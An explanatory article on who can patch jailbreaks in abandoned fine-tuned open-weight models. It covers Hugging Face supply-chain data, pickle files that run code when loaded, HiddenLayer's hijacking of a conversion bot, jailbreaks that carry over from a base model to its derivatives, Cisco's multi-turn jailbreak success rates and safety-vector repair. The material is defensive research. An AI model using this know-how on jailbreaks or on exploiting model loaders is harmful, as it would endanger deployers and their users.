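# Who fixes a jailbreak in a fine-tuned model that nobody maintains

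## What patching means for a fine-tuned model without a maintainer

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers that a developer sets through training and stores in files. Some developers keep these files on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machine, alter it and publish the result under a new name. People have published hundreds of thousands of these altered versions.

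Some of those people later stop answering messages. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maintainer privately and wait for a repair, but if they find a way past the safety training of one of these models, there is no maintainer to tell. The company behind the original model, the site that hosts the files, and the people who run the model may still be able to act. They differ a good deal in what they can change and in how likely a change is to reach copies already on people's machines.

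### From a base model to a file on a private machine

The original released model is the base model, and anything made from it is a derivative. *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mapped 1.82 million models on Hugging Face, the largest hub (a platform that hosts models for download), as of June 2025. Of the 540,838 derivatives it traced, 79% were fine-tuned, 19% quantised and 2% merged. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, such as a company's support conversations, and it changes the weights. Quantising stores the weights at lower precision, which shrinks the file and lets a smaller machine run the model, with some loss of quality. Merging combines two or more models into one.

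People also build on other people's derivatives. The chains of descent averaged six steps, and the longest had forty. Downloads fall along the chain, from an average of 469,382 for models in the first third to 1,029 for those in the last third. *Economies of Open Intelligence* likewise attributes only 7% of downloads to models two or more rounds of derivation down. A typical derivative far down a chain has few users, so the trouble lies with the exceptions that have many.

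Records of model lineage, meaning which model was derived from which, have large gaps. Chen and colleagues checked 378 much-downloaded text models by hand and found that about a third of the actual derivatives had no parent model listed. A developer who wanted to warn everyone building on a flawed base model would start with a list missing about a third of them.

A hub gives each model a repository, which holds the weights files and a documentation page called a model card. A typical example, Hugging Face's *Mistral 7B v0.1 GGUF* page, offers a quantised copy of a base model from the French company Mistral AI. The copy comes in twelve versions, from 3.08 gigabytes at the lowest precision to 7.70 at the highest, and the card advises users to download only one. The user then runs the model locally with loading software such as llama.cpp, LM Studio or Ollama. Once downloaded, the file works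 without the hub, and nothing inside it checks for a newer version. Some loading programs check the original address for changed files when they start with a network connection, but this helps only if somebody has changed the files.

### Who looks after three million models

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. In September, when NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face, NVIDIA's chief executive said it had more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users.

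Most of these repositories get little attention. According to Hugging Face's spring report on open-source AI (2026), about half the models have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Wu and colleagues found 967,002 repositories that were at least six months old and large enough to hold a real model, and only 66,909 of them had two or more likes. However, independent developers, many of whom quantise and redistribute other people's models, raised their share of downloads from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, so one person's upload can be downloaded many times.

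Maintenance is harder to count than uploads. Over 17 weeks in the spring and early summer of 2025, Chen and colleagues found a substantive change after the initial upload in 8.0% of models. They excluded documentation edits and searched change titles for words such as "update" or "fix", so the 8.0% includes new training checkpoints and routine file changes as well as repairs. The other 92% are not necessarily abandoned, because a model left unchanged for four months may be finished and have an owner who would still answer an email. An unknown share of them are abandoned in the sense used here, meaning that the model is still available or in use but its uploader no longer answers reports or publishes fixes.

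Even when an uploader publishes a better version, people may keep using the old one. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), a study of 52,227 repositories, found that many developers put new releases in separate repositories instead of updating the existing one. Hugging Face model cards have a field for naming a newer version, but Chen and colleagues found it filled in on 1,899 cards, or 0.1% of the total.

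The best-known uploader to have stopped is Tom Jobbins, who publishes as TheBloke. He used to convert other people's models into quantised files soon after their release, supported by donations and a grant from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. As of June 2026, the newest repository on his Hugging Face profile dated from 31 January 2024.

Downloads of his files continued. In September 2026, Hugging Face's *llama 2 7b GGUF* page, for his conversion of a 2023 Meta model, showed 16,993 downloads in the previous month. The Mistral copy described above had 9,960 in August. DEV.co, a third-party directory, gives 85,100 downloads in 30 days in its *Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2-GGUF* entry, for another of his conversions, last updated in December 2023, but that figure is second-hand and less reliable. All these figures can include downloads by automated systems, so they don't measure how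 many people downloaded the models. Some downloads may come from software that uses his files as a standard source. In June 2026, Xinference's *mistral instruct v0.2* documentation still listed his files as the ones the program downloads when a user asks for that model.

Users also kept posting on Hugging Face's page for *Llama-2-7B-Chat-GGUF*. In May 2026, two reports of a wrong numerical constant in the files were still listed there, more than two years after users opened them, near a post from someone waiting for a conversion of Llama 3. The constant has nothing to do with safety, but a safety report would end up in the same list. Following the Llama 2 7B card's instructions for reporting problems wouldn't help either, because that section was copied from Meta's original card and gives only Meta's addresses. Meta did not make these files and cannot change them in TheBloke's repository.

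### Jailbreaks, malicious files and safeguards removed on purpose

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. It exploits a weakness in the model's behaviour; the file is safe to open, the weights are the ones the uploader meant to publish, and any harm comes from what the model writes. Security specialists would call this weakness a flaw, a broad term for behaviour or conditions that allow someone to violate a safety, security or other policy. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which runs the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability more narrowly, as an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. People disagree about whether a jailbreak qualifies.

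Malicious code in a model file is a different problem from a jailbreak, though news reports often conflate them. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, describe two ways for it to get in. Some file formats can run code when a program opens them, and some models need accompanying scripts that the user has to allow. Attackers have used such files to steal credentials from whoever loads the model and to open a remote connection into that person's computer. The damage can happen before the model generates any text. The study examined around 45,000 repositories that contain custom code, though most such code has a legitimate purpose. This problem is more tractable than a jailbreak because a scanner can look for the code and a maintainer can remove it without retraining the model.

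*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Privately reporting a jailbreak to the uploader of such a model is pointless, since the model does what its maker wanted. The question is whether a hub should host the model at all.

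Outsiders can't always tell whether someone weakened a model's refusals deliberately or by accident. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can also bring out harmful behaviour. Someone who trains a model on cooking questions may weaken its refusals without knowing it, and a stranger who tests the result sees only that it answers questions it should refuse. The model card may explain what happened, if the uploader wrote one.

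### Disclosure when nobody answers

In a hypothetical case, someone fine-tuned a chat model from a well-known base and uploaded it to a model hub, where it gets 40,000 downloads a month. The uploader has not answered a message for 18 months. A researcher now has a jailbreak that works on the model.

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishing after they have had time to do so. For ordinary software it has six steps. With the invented model they go like this:

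1. Find. The researcher reproduces the jailbreak and writes it down. Open weights make this easier than usual, since anyone can test the model at home.
2. Notify. The researcher writes to the uploader and gets no reply. The discussion page under the model is public, so posting the details there would amount to publishing them.
3. Embargo. Both sides normally keep quiet for an agreed period, often some weeks or months, while the maintainer works. Here nobody is working, and the silence only postpones the warning.
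4. Fix. Another developer can retrain the model and upload the result, but under another name. The 40,000 monthly downloads keep going to the old address.
5. Publish. The researcher can do this alone. Without a fix, however, the announcement gives attackers something to use and leaves deployers, the people and organisations that run the model, with nothing to install.
6. Update. Deployers who hear of a corrected copy have to find it, judge whether to trust a stranger's version, and replace their own.

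The uploader's silence is only part of the problem. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected 312,868 security discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub and read a sample of 753 closely. Developers could often name a remedy for problems in the surrounding software, but concrete solutions for problems in the model or its training data were scarce and often indirect. So an attentive maintainer would certainly improve the second and third steps, but only might improve the fourth.

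The last step is weak even when a large company supports the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers then found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for every user. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which people download more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI stopped offering that model, existing copies would still run.

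### Four responses, and who could make them

To patch ordinary software, a programmer changes the faulty lines and sends out a small update, which many programs install on their own. A language model rarely has a separate faulty part to replace. Its readiness to refuse is spread across a great many weights, and a developer who retrains it to resist a jailbreak usually ends up with a whole new weights file of several gigabytes. Anyone who had quantised the old model must then quantise the new one, which for the Mistral repository would mean twelve new files. Each deployer has to choose to download the result and should test it before using it, because retraining can also disrupt things that worked. Researchers are trying to make smaller patches that a deployer can add without the uploader's help. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes one and describes organisations that must deploy, block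 or patch another party's fine-tuned model without knowing fully how its maker trained it.

Changing the weights is the response called repair here, and there are three others. To mitigate is to add protection around the model, such as a filter that inspects what goes in and what comes out. To warn is to tell users. To withdraw is to stop distribution. Seven parties could make one or more of these responses:

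| Party | Repair | Mitigate | Warn | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader | Upload new weights at the same address | Supply a filter or a safer default instruction | Edit the model card | Delete the repository |
| Base-model developer | Retrain the base; each derivative still needs remaking | Publish a filter that others can use | Post a notice on the base model's card | Remove the base, leaving other people's derivatives in place |
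| Hub | Host a corrected copy made by someone else | Restrict who can download | Label the model's page | Take the repository down |
| Maker of the loading software | None | Change default settings or instructions | Show a message when the model loads | Drop the model from a built-in list |
| Deployer | Fine-tune its own copy, or switch to another model | Run filters | Tell its own users | Stop running the model |
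| Coordinator | None | Recommend protections | Pass reports on and publish an advisory | None |
| Regulator | Order a responsible party to act, if the law names one | The same | Issue a public notice | Order a supplier to stop, where the law allows |

A coordinator passes reports between people who find flaws and people who can fix them, and many countries have a public one for software. Both the coordinator and the regulator rely on other people to act, which limits them when a model has no maintainer.

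The base-model developer seems the natural substitute for an absent uploader because it knows the most about flaws that began in the base model, but no developer will retest every derivative. Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report from the summer of 2026, reports 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Only testing can show whether a derivative shares its parent's weakness, and fine-tuning can add new weaknesses.

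Mitigation deserves more credit than it tends to get in discussions of open weights. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the weights can trivially switch off a filter that sits outside the model, so such a filter will not stop a determined misuser who has them. But a shop that runs the invented chat model on its website keeps both the model and the filter on its own server, where a customer who types in the jailbreak cannot change either. The filter protects a deployer who wants protection, though the shop first has to learn that it needs one.

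That is hard to arrange. In January 2026, the security research group SentinelLABS published *Silent Brothers*, a study of machines that run Ollama, made with the internet-scanning company Censys. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Over 293 days, the study recorded 175,108 such open machines in 130 countries. About 23,000 of them formed a persistent core that produced most of the activity, while 36% of the total appeared only once. The scan covered only machines open to the internet, so the number of people who run models privately must be larger, but we can't determine from the scan how much larger.

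The researchers could not classify the network for 16% to 19% of the records, depending on the method, let alone identify an owner to notify. They concluded that no central action could shut these machines down. At least 201 of the machines ran a standard instruction telling the model to ignore its safeguards, and the people who set those up would be unlikely to install a fix.

The same scan found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, were the three most common families by every measure, and that 48% of the machines had the same quantised format. SentinelLABS treats this uniformity as a danger because one weakness could affect a large share of the machines at once. It also means that a change to a widely used loading program could reach many machines that already hold the files, if their owners update the program. A loader cannot retrain a model, but it could recognise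 a known file and show a warning without any action from the invented model's absent uploader.

Even the uploader's return would not fully solve the problem. A hub normally lets anyone download an open model without an account, so there is no contact list for the people behind those 40,000 monthly downloads. The uploader could replace the files and put a notice at the top of the model card, but people who downloaded the model a year ago have little reason to look there.

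## The unsafe-file flaw: how far it spread and who closed it

Some model files can run code when a program opens them. They are a useful precedent for jailbreaks because most of the people who dealt with them did so without involving the uploaders. Hugging Face first tried to replace the unsafe files, which required each owner's consent. The developers of the loading software then changed how it reads such files, without needing anyone's consent. Anyone who installs the newer software is protected, even when opening a file whose uploader left years ago.

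### Why opening a pickle file can run code

Python, the language of most AI software, has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects to disk. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, saves weights in this format by default. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, a pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the program that opens the file carries them out in order. One kind of instruction imports a Python function by name, and another calls that function with values from the file.

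A harmless model file uses both kinds, for example to call the PyTorch function that turns stored numbers back into a tensor (a grid of numbers). But whoever makes the file chooses the functions, and some Python functions execute any text they are given as code. Hugging Face demonstrates this by adding one such instruction to a file that holds a short message. Opening the file prints a taunt, then returns the original message intact. Someone who loaded a model altered this way could see it work normally and suspect nothing.

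Hugging Face developed another format, safetensors, to avoid this. A safetensors file holds the names, shapes and values of the tensors, and the loading program copies them into memory as data. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker can't insert one.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) points out that safetensors cannot save a model's architecture or the current state of its training, and that some developers need the older pickle format for compatibility. Pickle has therefore remained in use. *PickleBall* (2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in about 44.9% of them. Many of these repositories also offer a safetensors version, and those with both formats drew 1.70 billion downloads a month.

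### Where 16,977 flagged models ended up

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced what happened to models after a scanner marked them as unsafe. It started from the security company Protect AI's public database of scan results, which listed 16,977 such models on Hugging Face in January 2026. The database covers files that run code when loaded, models with hidden changes to their structure, and models that perform unsafe operations while running.

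The researchers searched GitHub for the exact name of each model. They also queried Hugging Face for models whose listed base was a flagged model, and for Spaces that used one. Spaces are applications that people host on Hugging Face, often to let visitors try a model in a browser.

| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 code repositories |
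| Software packages from those repositories | 68 | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Declared derivatives on Hugging Face | 136 | 419 fine-tuned models |
| Spaces | 657 | 1,239 applications |

More than three quarters of the flagged models did not turn up in public code. Four of the flagged models account for 206 of the 419 derivatives. The most reused is YOLO11, an image-recognition model from the company Ultralytics, with 100 derivatives.

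The number of mentions is a rough measure of danger. The most mentioned model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny model that Hugging Face made for automated software tests. A mention also doesn't show that anyone ran the program. But the search missed programs that assemble a model's name while running, and it could not cover private code.

To see how developers used the models, Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code. They looked for recurring patterns in how a model's name reached a function that downloads or loads it. None of these patterns included a check of where the file came from or whether somebody had altered it. Some programs tested a condition before loading, but only to choose a model or see whether a saved copy already existed. The scanner's warning appeared only on a web page, and the program that opened the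 file did not receive it.

Of the 419 derivatives, 43 had flags of their own. This may be an undercount, since the database had not scanned every derivative. The list of derivatives is also incomplete, because it depends on uploaders naming the base model, and many don't.

Fine-tuning passes on a parent's weights, with changes, but not the parent's file, so the 43 also shouldn't be read as cases of inheritance in the usual sense. When someone loads an unsafe parent, any malicious code in the file runs on that person's machine. The training software then writes a new file for the child, in whatever format its settings specify. The study's figures fit this account. Of the 3,765 flagged models that declare a parent, only 57 have a parent that is also flagged. In most cases, the person who saved the derivative seems to have created the unsafe file.

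### What a flag means

A flag does not establish that a file is malicious. For example, the entry *jameslahm / yoloe* in the database, which the security company Palo Alto Networks now hosts, has the description "PyTorch Model Arbitrary Code Execution Detected at Model Load Time", the verdict "Unsafe" and the date of the scan. It contains nothing about what the code does or whether anyone meant harm. The company's explanation of a related flag, *PAIT-PKL-100*, describes what could happen if an attacker controlled the contents of a pickle file. Nguyen and colleagues refer at one point to "confirmed malicious artifacts", but records of this kind cannot support that description.

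Sometimes a scanner's warning is about a file other than the weights. On Hugging Face's *distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-imdb* page, the scanner marked the safetensors weights as safe but labeled a small pickle file of training settings, which the uploader had left in the repository, as "unsafe". The functions it listed for that file included ordinary parts of the training software.

Scanners also miss malicious code. Hugging Face's scanner checks which functions a pickle file would import, without running the file, and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that the method is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final check to the user. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which attackers' code got past PickleScan, a widely used detection tool.

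### The case of distilbert-student

The study's main example is distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student (distilbert-student for short), a small model that judges the tone of a text, published on Hugging Face by the user lxyuan. No flagged model except test models appears more often in public code. Nguyen and colleagues found 594 mentions in 449 repositories, along with 82 Spaces and 24 models fine-tuned from it. People had downloaded those 24 models 11,925 times, about half of all downloads of the 419 derivatives in the study.

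Only four of the 24 children had moved to safetensors, and the other 20 still used the older format. The database had not scanned most of the children, but several had triggered warnings about their pickle files. If lxyuan replaced the parent's file, the files in those 20 children would not change, because they belong to other people.

Their owners may be hard to engage. The Hugging Face page for *distilbert-new2*, one of the children, names lxyuan's model as the base and gives an accuracy of about 60% on an unknown dataset. The sections on the model's description, intended uses and training data contain only "More information needed". If the uploader had deleted the line naming the base model, the study's method would not have found this child.

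Some of the wider exposure is less alarming on inspection. A prominent example in the study is Activepieces, an open-source tool for automating office tasks. Its Hugging Face plugin mentions distilbert-student, and the project publishes ready-to-run packages of its software. But the plugin is written in TypeScript, and pickle is a Python format, so the mention shows only that Activepieces can refer to the model, not that it opens the file on its own servers.

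distilbert-student is also not clearly abandoned. In November 2024 Hugging Face listed its last update as 24 June 2023, but a listing from 2025 showed an update made 12 days before that listing. The update could have been anything from a new line on the model card to a new weights file, but someone with control of the repository made it. The scan that Nguyen and colleagues cite dates from 2024, so it may describe an older version of the files.

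The two listings also show 2.51 million and 1.32 million downloads, both well above the 655,000 that the study reports as an accumulated total. Hugging Face displays only recent downloads, so the study's number is probably monthly, and the model is more popular than the study suggests.

### Changing other people's repositories

Hugging Face's first large effort was to convert the files in their existing repositories. It set up a service with a web form where anyone could enter the name of a public repository. The service fetched the PyTorch file, converted it to safetensors and opened a change request on the repository from an official account called SFconvertbot. Users did not have to own the model, so a stranger could start the repair of an abandoned one.

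Only the model's owner could finish the conversion, by accepting the bot's request. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) reports that developers were not merging these requests. Some did, as the *imdb-binary-sentiment-analysis* page on Hugging Face shows, but almost two years later that model's old pickle file was still there beside the new one. The study advises owners to delete the old file after converting, because a program may still load it by accident, and warns that the two files can differ if someone later updates only one of them.

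If the owner never answers, the converted file remains available because Hugging Face keeps each change request in a branch, a parallel version of the repository with its own address. Hugging Face's *finetuning-sentiment-model* page shows one of these branches, which contains the bot's safetensors file. A careful user can download the model from there, but most users will never look, and programs normally download the main version.

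The service had a more serious problem, which the AI security company HiddenLayer described in *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*. To convert a pickle file, the service had to open it, and it used PyTorch's ordinary loading function. When HiddenLayer's researchers submitted a malicious model, their code ran inside the service.

The same environment held the access token, a kind of password, for SFconvertbot. An attacker who took it could have sent change requests to any repository on the site under the official bot's name. They could also have altered the service to tamper with every model that other people submitted afterwards. The researchers stopped before taking the token and told Hugging Face about the flaw before publishing their findings on 21 February 2024. They reported no abuse but said someone might have found the same opening earlier.

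By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions, and both Microsoft and Google had accepted some of them. One of these was to a Google image model downloaded more than 3.8 million times in the previous month. Owners had good reason to trust a security improvement from Hugging Face but no easy way to check it, because nobody can compare two weights files by eye.

Requiring owners to accept each change prevented many safe conversions from taking effect, but it would also have stopped a hijacked bot from altering repositories whose owners were gone. Letting hubs repair abandoned models without consent would have removed that protection. Hugging Face continued converting models, and the bot's file in the branch described above dates from around December 2024, well after HiddenLayer's report.

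### Changing the software that opens the files

PyTorch's developers were able to address the flaw without access to anyone's repository by changing torch.load, the library's function for opening saved models. When its weights_only setting is on, the function accepts only a short list of operations needed to rebuild weights. The setting was off by default for a long time. It has been on by default since version 2.6, though programmers can still turn it off.

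The change affected much existing code. Nguyen and colleagues found 533 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could let code in the file run. In 261 of these, the programmer had disabled an available safeguard or left it unset. This count includes calls to torch.load that don't set weights_only. Such calls are dangerous under older versions of PyTorch, but version 2.6 and later protect them without any edit to the code. The other 272 places used simpler functions that offer no such safeguard.

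Stricter loading also stopped Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and training models, from resuming some interrupted training runs, because the saved files contained objects that PyTorch now blocked. The library's developers had to approve some of these objects explicitly, in a change recorded in SemanticDiff's *Add safe_globals to resume training on PyTorch 2.6*.

On 18 April 2025 the public learned that a malicious file could run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, even with weights_only turned on. The record at INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), rates the flaw as critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10 on the current scale. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, noted in the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* that PyTorch's documentation had described weights_only as safe.

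The cause was an old file format that PyTorch still supported. According to a comment on Red Hat Bugzilla, the bug tracker for Red Hat and Fedora Linux, PyTorch could load files in this format only by the unsafe method, and did so whatever the setting. The fix added a check that prevents this.

PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed this flaw and turned the weights_only setting on by default. The flaw affected people on older versions, including careful developers who had turned the setting on themselves. Among them were the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models on servers, who had turned it on in response to an earlier report of malicious models. Averlon's later advisory, *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw*, explained that this did not solve the problem with any PyTorch version before 2.6.0.

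The Transformers developers then made the library refuse to load weights from old pickle files with an outdated PyTorch. Safetensors files are exempt. But part of the library's training code still opened one kind of saved file without the safe setting, according to *CVE-2026-1839*, an entry in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities. The file records the state of the random-number generator so that training can resume exactly where it stopped. The flaw mattered only with PyTorch versions below 2.6, and OSV rates it as medium severity. The advisory appeared on 7 April 2026, and the developers fixed the flaw in version 5.0.0rc3.

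### How far the loading fix reaches

Updating PyTorch protects a user from every dangerous pickle file already on their disk, including files whose uploaders can't be found. The update doesn't alter the files, and the user doesn't have to know which ones are dangerous. It covers far more files than a hub does by replacing one.

But users do have to update, and routine software maintenance helps with that. Ultralytics, whose YOLO11 has so many derivatives in Nguyen and colleagues' study, posted a *Community Notice* telling users to move to PyTorch 2.6.0 or later. Fedora, which distributes its own PyTorch package, was slower. A contributor proposed a fix for Fedora 42 on 25 December 2025, eight months after the flaw became public. Most of the packages in Nguyen and colleagues' count are container images, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs. An image built with an old PyTorch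 keeps that version until someone builds a new image, so an abandoned application can keep the flaw even after the library's developers have fixed it.

Programmers can also switch the protection off. In February 2026 HiddenLayer reported that Flair, a library for analysing text, set weights_only to false when loading one type of model, which left its users exposed whatever the default was. The restricted loader can also have faults. In January 2026 PyTorch's developers disclosed another high-severity flaw, also found by Zhou. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), a malicious file could corrupt memory during loading, and an attacker might use this to run code.

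Safetensors avoids the pickle instructions, but it protects only the weights. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found three Python libraries, including NVIDIA's NeMo, that could run code hidden in a model's metadata, the descriptive settings that accompany the weights. Each library needed its own repair, and again the people to ask were its developers, not the thousands of people who had uploaded models for it.

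Nguyen and colleagues observe that many AI libraries depend on the same few functions for downloading and opening models. They suggest that those functions should warn users or ask for approval when someone requests a model that a scanner has flagged. Relying on so few functions is also a risk. In an attack on Ultralytics' YOLO software, intruders altered the parts that download and load models so that they ran cryptocurrency-mining malware first, even for users who had chosen a safe model.

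### Why the same fix does not work for a jailbreak

PyTorch's developers could block dangerous instructions in model files because a model does not need them. The loader rejects them and still reads all the weights, so the model produces the same output as before. No one has to retrain it or check whether it performs worse.

A jailbreak is ordinary text, and the model responds to it using the same weights that produce its useful answers, so the flaw can't be separated from the weights as it can in an unsafe file. Converting a chat model from pickle to safetensors leaves the weights unchanged, and a jailbreak that worked before the conversion will still work after it. Only further training would change how the model itself responds.

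## Experiments on weaknesses that fine-tuned models inherit, and on repairing them

A jailbreak report usually concerns one model. Before developers can act on it for a whole family of models, they need to know whether the others share the weakness. Several recent experiments provide evidence on this, and others measure how well an outsider can repair a fine-tuned model.

### Jailbreaks that carry over from the base model

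In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) created jailbreaks on several base models and tested them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The jailbreaks consistently worked better on fine-tunes of the model they came from than on fine-tunes of unrelated models. An attacker can therefore use a public base model to prepare jailbreaks for a company's private fine-tune without seeing it.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, suggest why. They found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer if it works strongly on the first model and the two models represent text internally in similar ways. Fine-tuning usually only partly changes these representations, so a derivative stays fairly similar to its base. A quantised copy should be even more similar, since nobody has trained it on anything new.

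These results describe a tendency, so a particular fine-tuned model may resist a jailbreak that works on its base model. Still, they give a base model's developer good reason to tell users of models derived from it about a confirmed jailbreak, and those users a reason to test it on their own copies.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Developers train aligned models to refuse harmful requests, among other things. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a model can lose some of its safety when someone fine-tunes it on ordinary, harmless data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both answered more harmful requests after training on school mathematics problems, film reviews labelled by sentiment, or code.

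The size of the effect varies considerably. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights on four language tasks, using 9,000 examples for each, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. On the BeaverTails test set, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B to sort news stories by topic raised its rate from 38% to 51%. The average rise across all models, tasks and test sets was 7.7 percentage points. In a few cases the rate fell, as when Llama-3-8B went from 41% to 36% on BeaverTails after training on yes-or-no reading questions.

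Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals while leaving its reasoning mostly intact. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested this in models that take spoken input. After fine-tuning, jailbreak success against Kimi-Audio rose by 53 points on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, while its accuracy on a reasoning test fell by only 5 points. An uploader who tested only whether the model still worked could easily miss the change.

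The researchers made all of these fine-tunes themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* instead audited models that other people had published on Hugging Face, scoring each from 0 to 100 on how well it resisted harmful requests. Derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored 4.9 points lower on average than Meta's aligned version. That average includes Meta's own pretrained model, which isn't really a derivative because it predates instruction training. Without it, the average drop is 3.1 points. Individual models ranged from 14 points below the aligned version to 6 points above it.

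Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B were 0.7 points safer on average, but they lost 20 points on a separate test of whether models answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model that refuses too much can look safe if it isn't also tested on harmless requests.

The audit favoured well-documented models and included some whose makers had deliberately weakened refusals, so its averages don't describe Hugging Face as a whole. It does show that the name of the base model is a poor guide to a derivative's safety, and that the safety notes on model cards were not much better.

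Even testing a fine-tuned model directly can give a misleading safety score. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models. Safety scores changed, often substantially, with the random seed used in training and with the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Two people could fine-tune the same base on the same data and get models with different safety scores. A gap of two or three points between a base and its derivative is therefore weak evidence of a change in safety.

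### Cisco's test of eight open-weight models

Some weaknesses exist before anyone fine-tunes the model. In November 2025, the networking and security company Cisco published *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a test of eight open-weight models, each from a different developer. The researchers treated each model as a black box, sending it text and reading its answers without looking inside. They sent every model 1,024 single messages designed to get past its safeguards. In a second test, an automated attacker spread its attempt over a conversation. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

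| Model | Success with a single message | Success over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Google Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.3% | 25.9% |

On average, 13% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 64% of attacks spread over a conversation. Cisco describes this as a twofold to tenfold increase, though its figures range from 1.7 to 8.5 times.

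The percentages use a broad definition of failure that includes revealing hidden instructions as well as producing harmful text. Cisco acknowledges that its automated judge may have flagged some safe responses and missed some real failures. Cisco also sells the testing product it used, and its report recommends buying this kind of protection. These caveats don't account for a gap of 70 points, but they are a reason not to compare these rates with those from other studies.

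Cisco attributes the differences between models to their developers' priorities, because some developers focus on capability and expect deployers to add safeguards. That is plausible, but Cisco inferred it largely from the developers' own documents. It tested only one model from each developer, and the models differ greatly in size. Gemma, which did best over several messages, is by far the smallest of the models whose names include their size.

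Cisco tested no third-party derivatives, so its study can't show how many inherit these weaknesses. But it shows how much a test can miss if it uses only single messages, as most of the repair experiments below do. A repaired model could refuse every harmful request in such a test and still comply with one in a longer conversation.

### Repair with a safety vector

*TRACE* (2026) notes that repeating full safety training for every customised model would take too much computing power. Developers have methods that need less, some of which strengthen the base model before fine-tuning or protect its refusals during fine-tuning. Once the uploader has gone, only methods that work on the finished model can still be used.

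Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed one of the simplest, which they call RESTA. It treats a model's weights as a long list of numbers and repairs the model by addition:

δ_safe = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + γ × δ_safe

The symbols mean the following:

- θ_aligned is the list of weights in the aligned model from which someone made the fine-tune.
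- θ_unaligned is the list of weights in a copy of the aligned model whose safety training the researchers have undone.
- δ_safe, the safety vector, is the difference between those two lists.
- θ_fine-tuned is the list of weights in the model that needs repair.
- γ (gamma) is a number that sets how much of the safety vector to add. The researchers used 0.5.
- θ_repaired is the list of weights after the repair.

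The subtraction cancels what the aligned and unaligned models have in common and leaves mainly the effect of safety training. The researchers made an unaligned copy instead of using the model from before alignment because developers usually train a model to be helpful and safe at the same time. Subtracting the earlier model would have mixed the effects of helpfulness training and safety training.

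Here is an example with an invented model that has only three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unaligned copy | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Safety vector | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Half the safety vector | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Repaired model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

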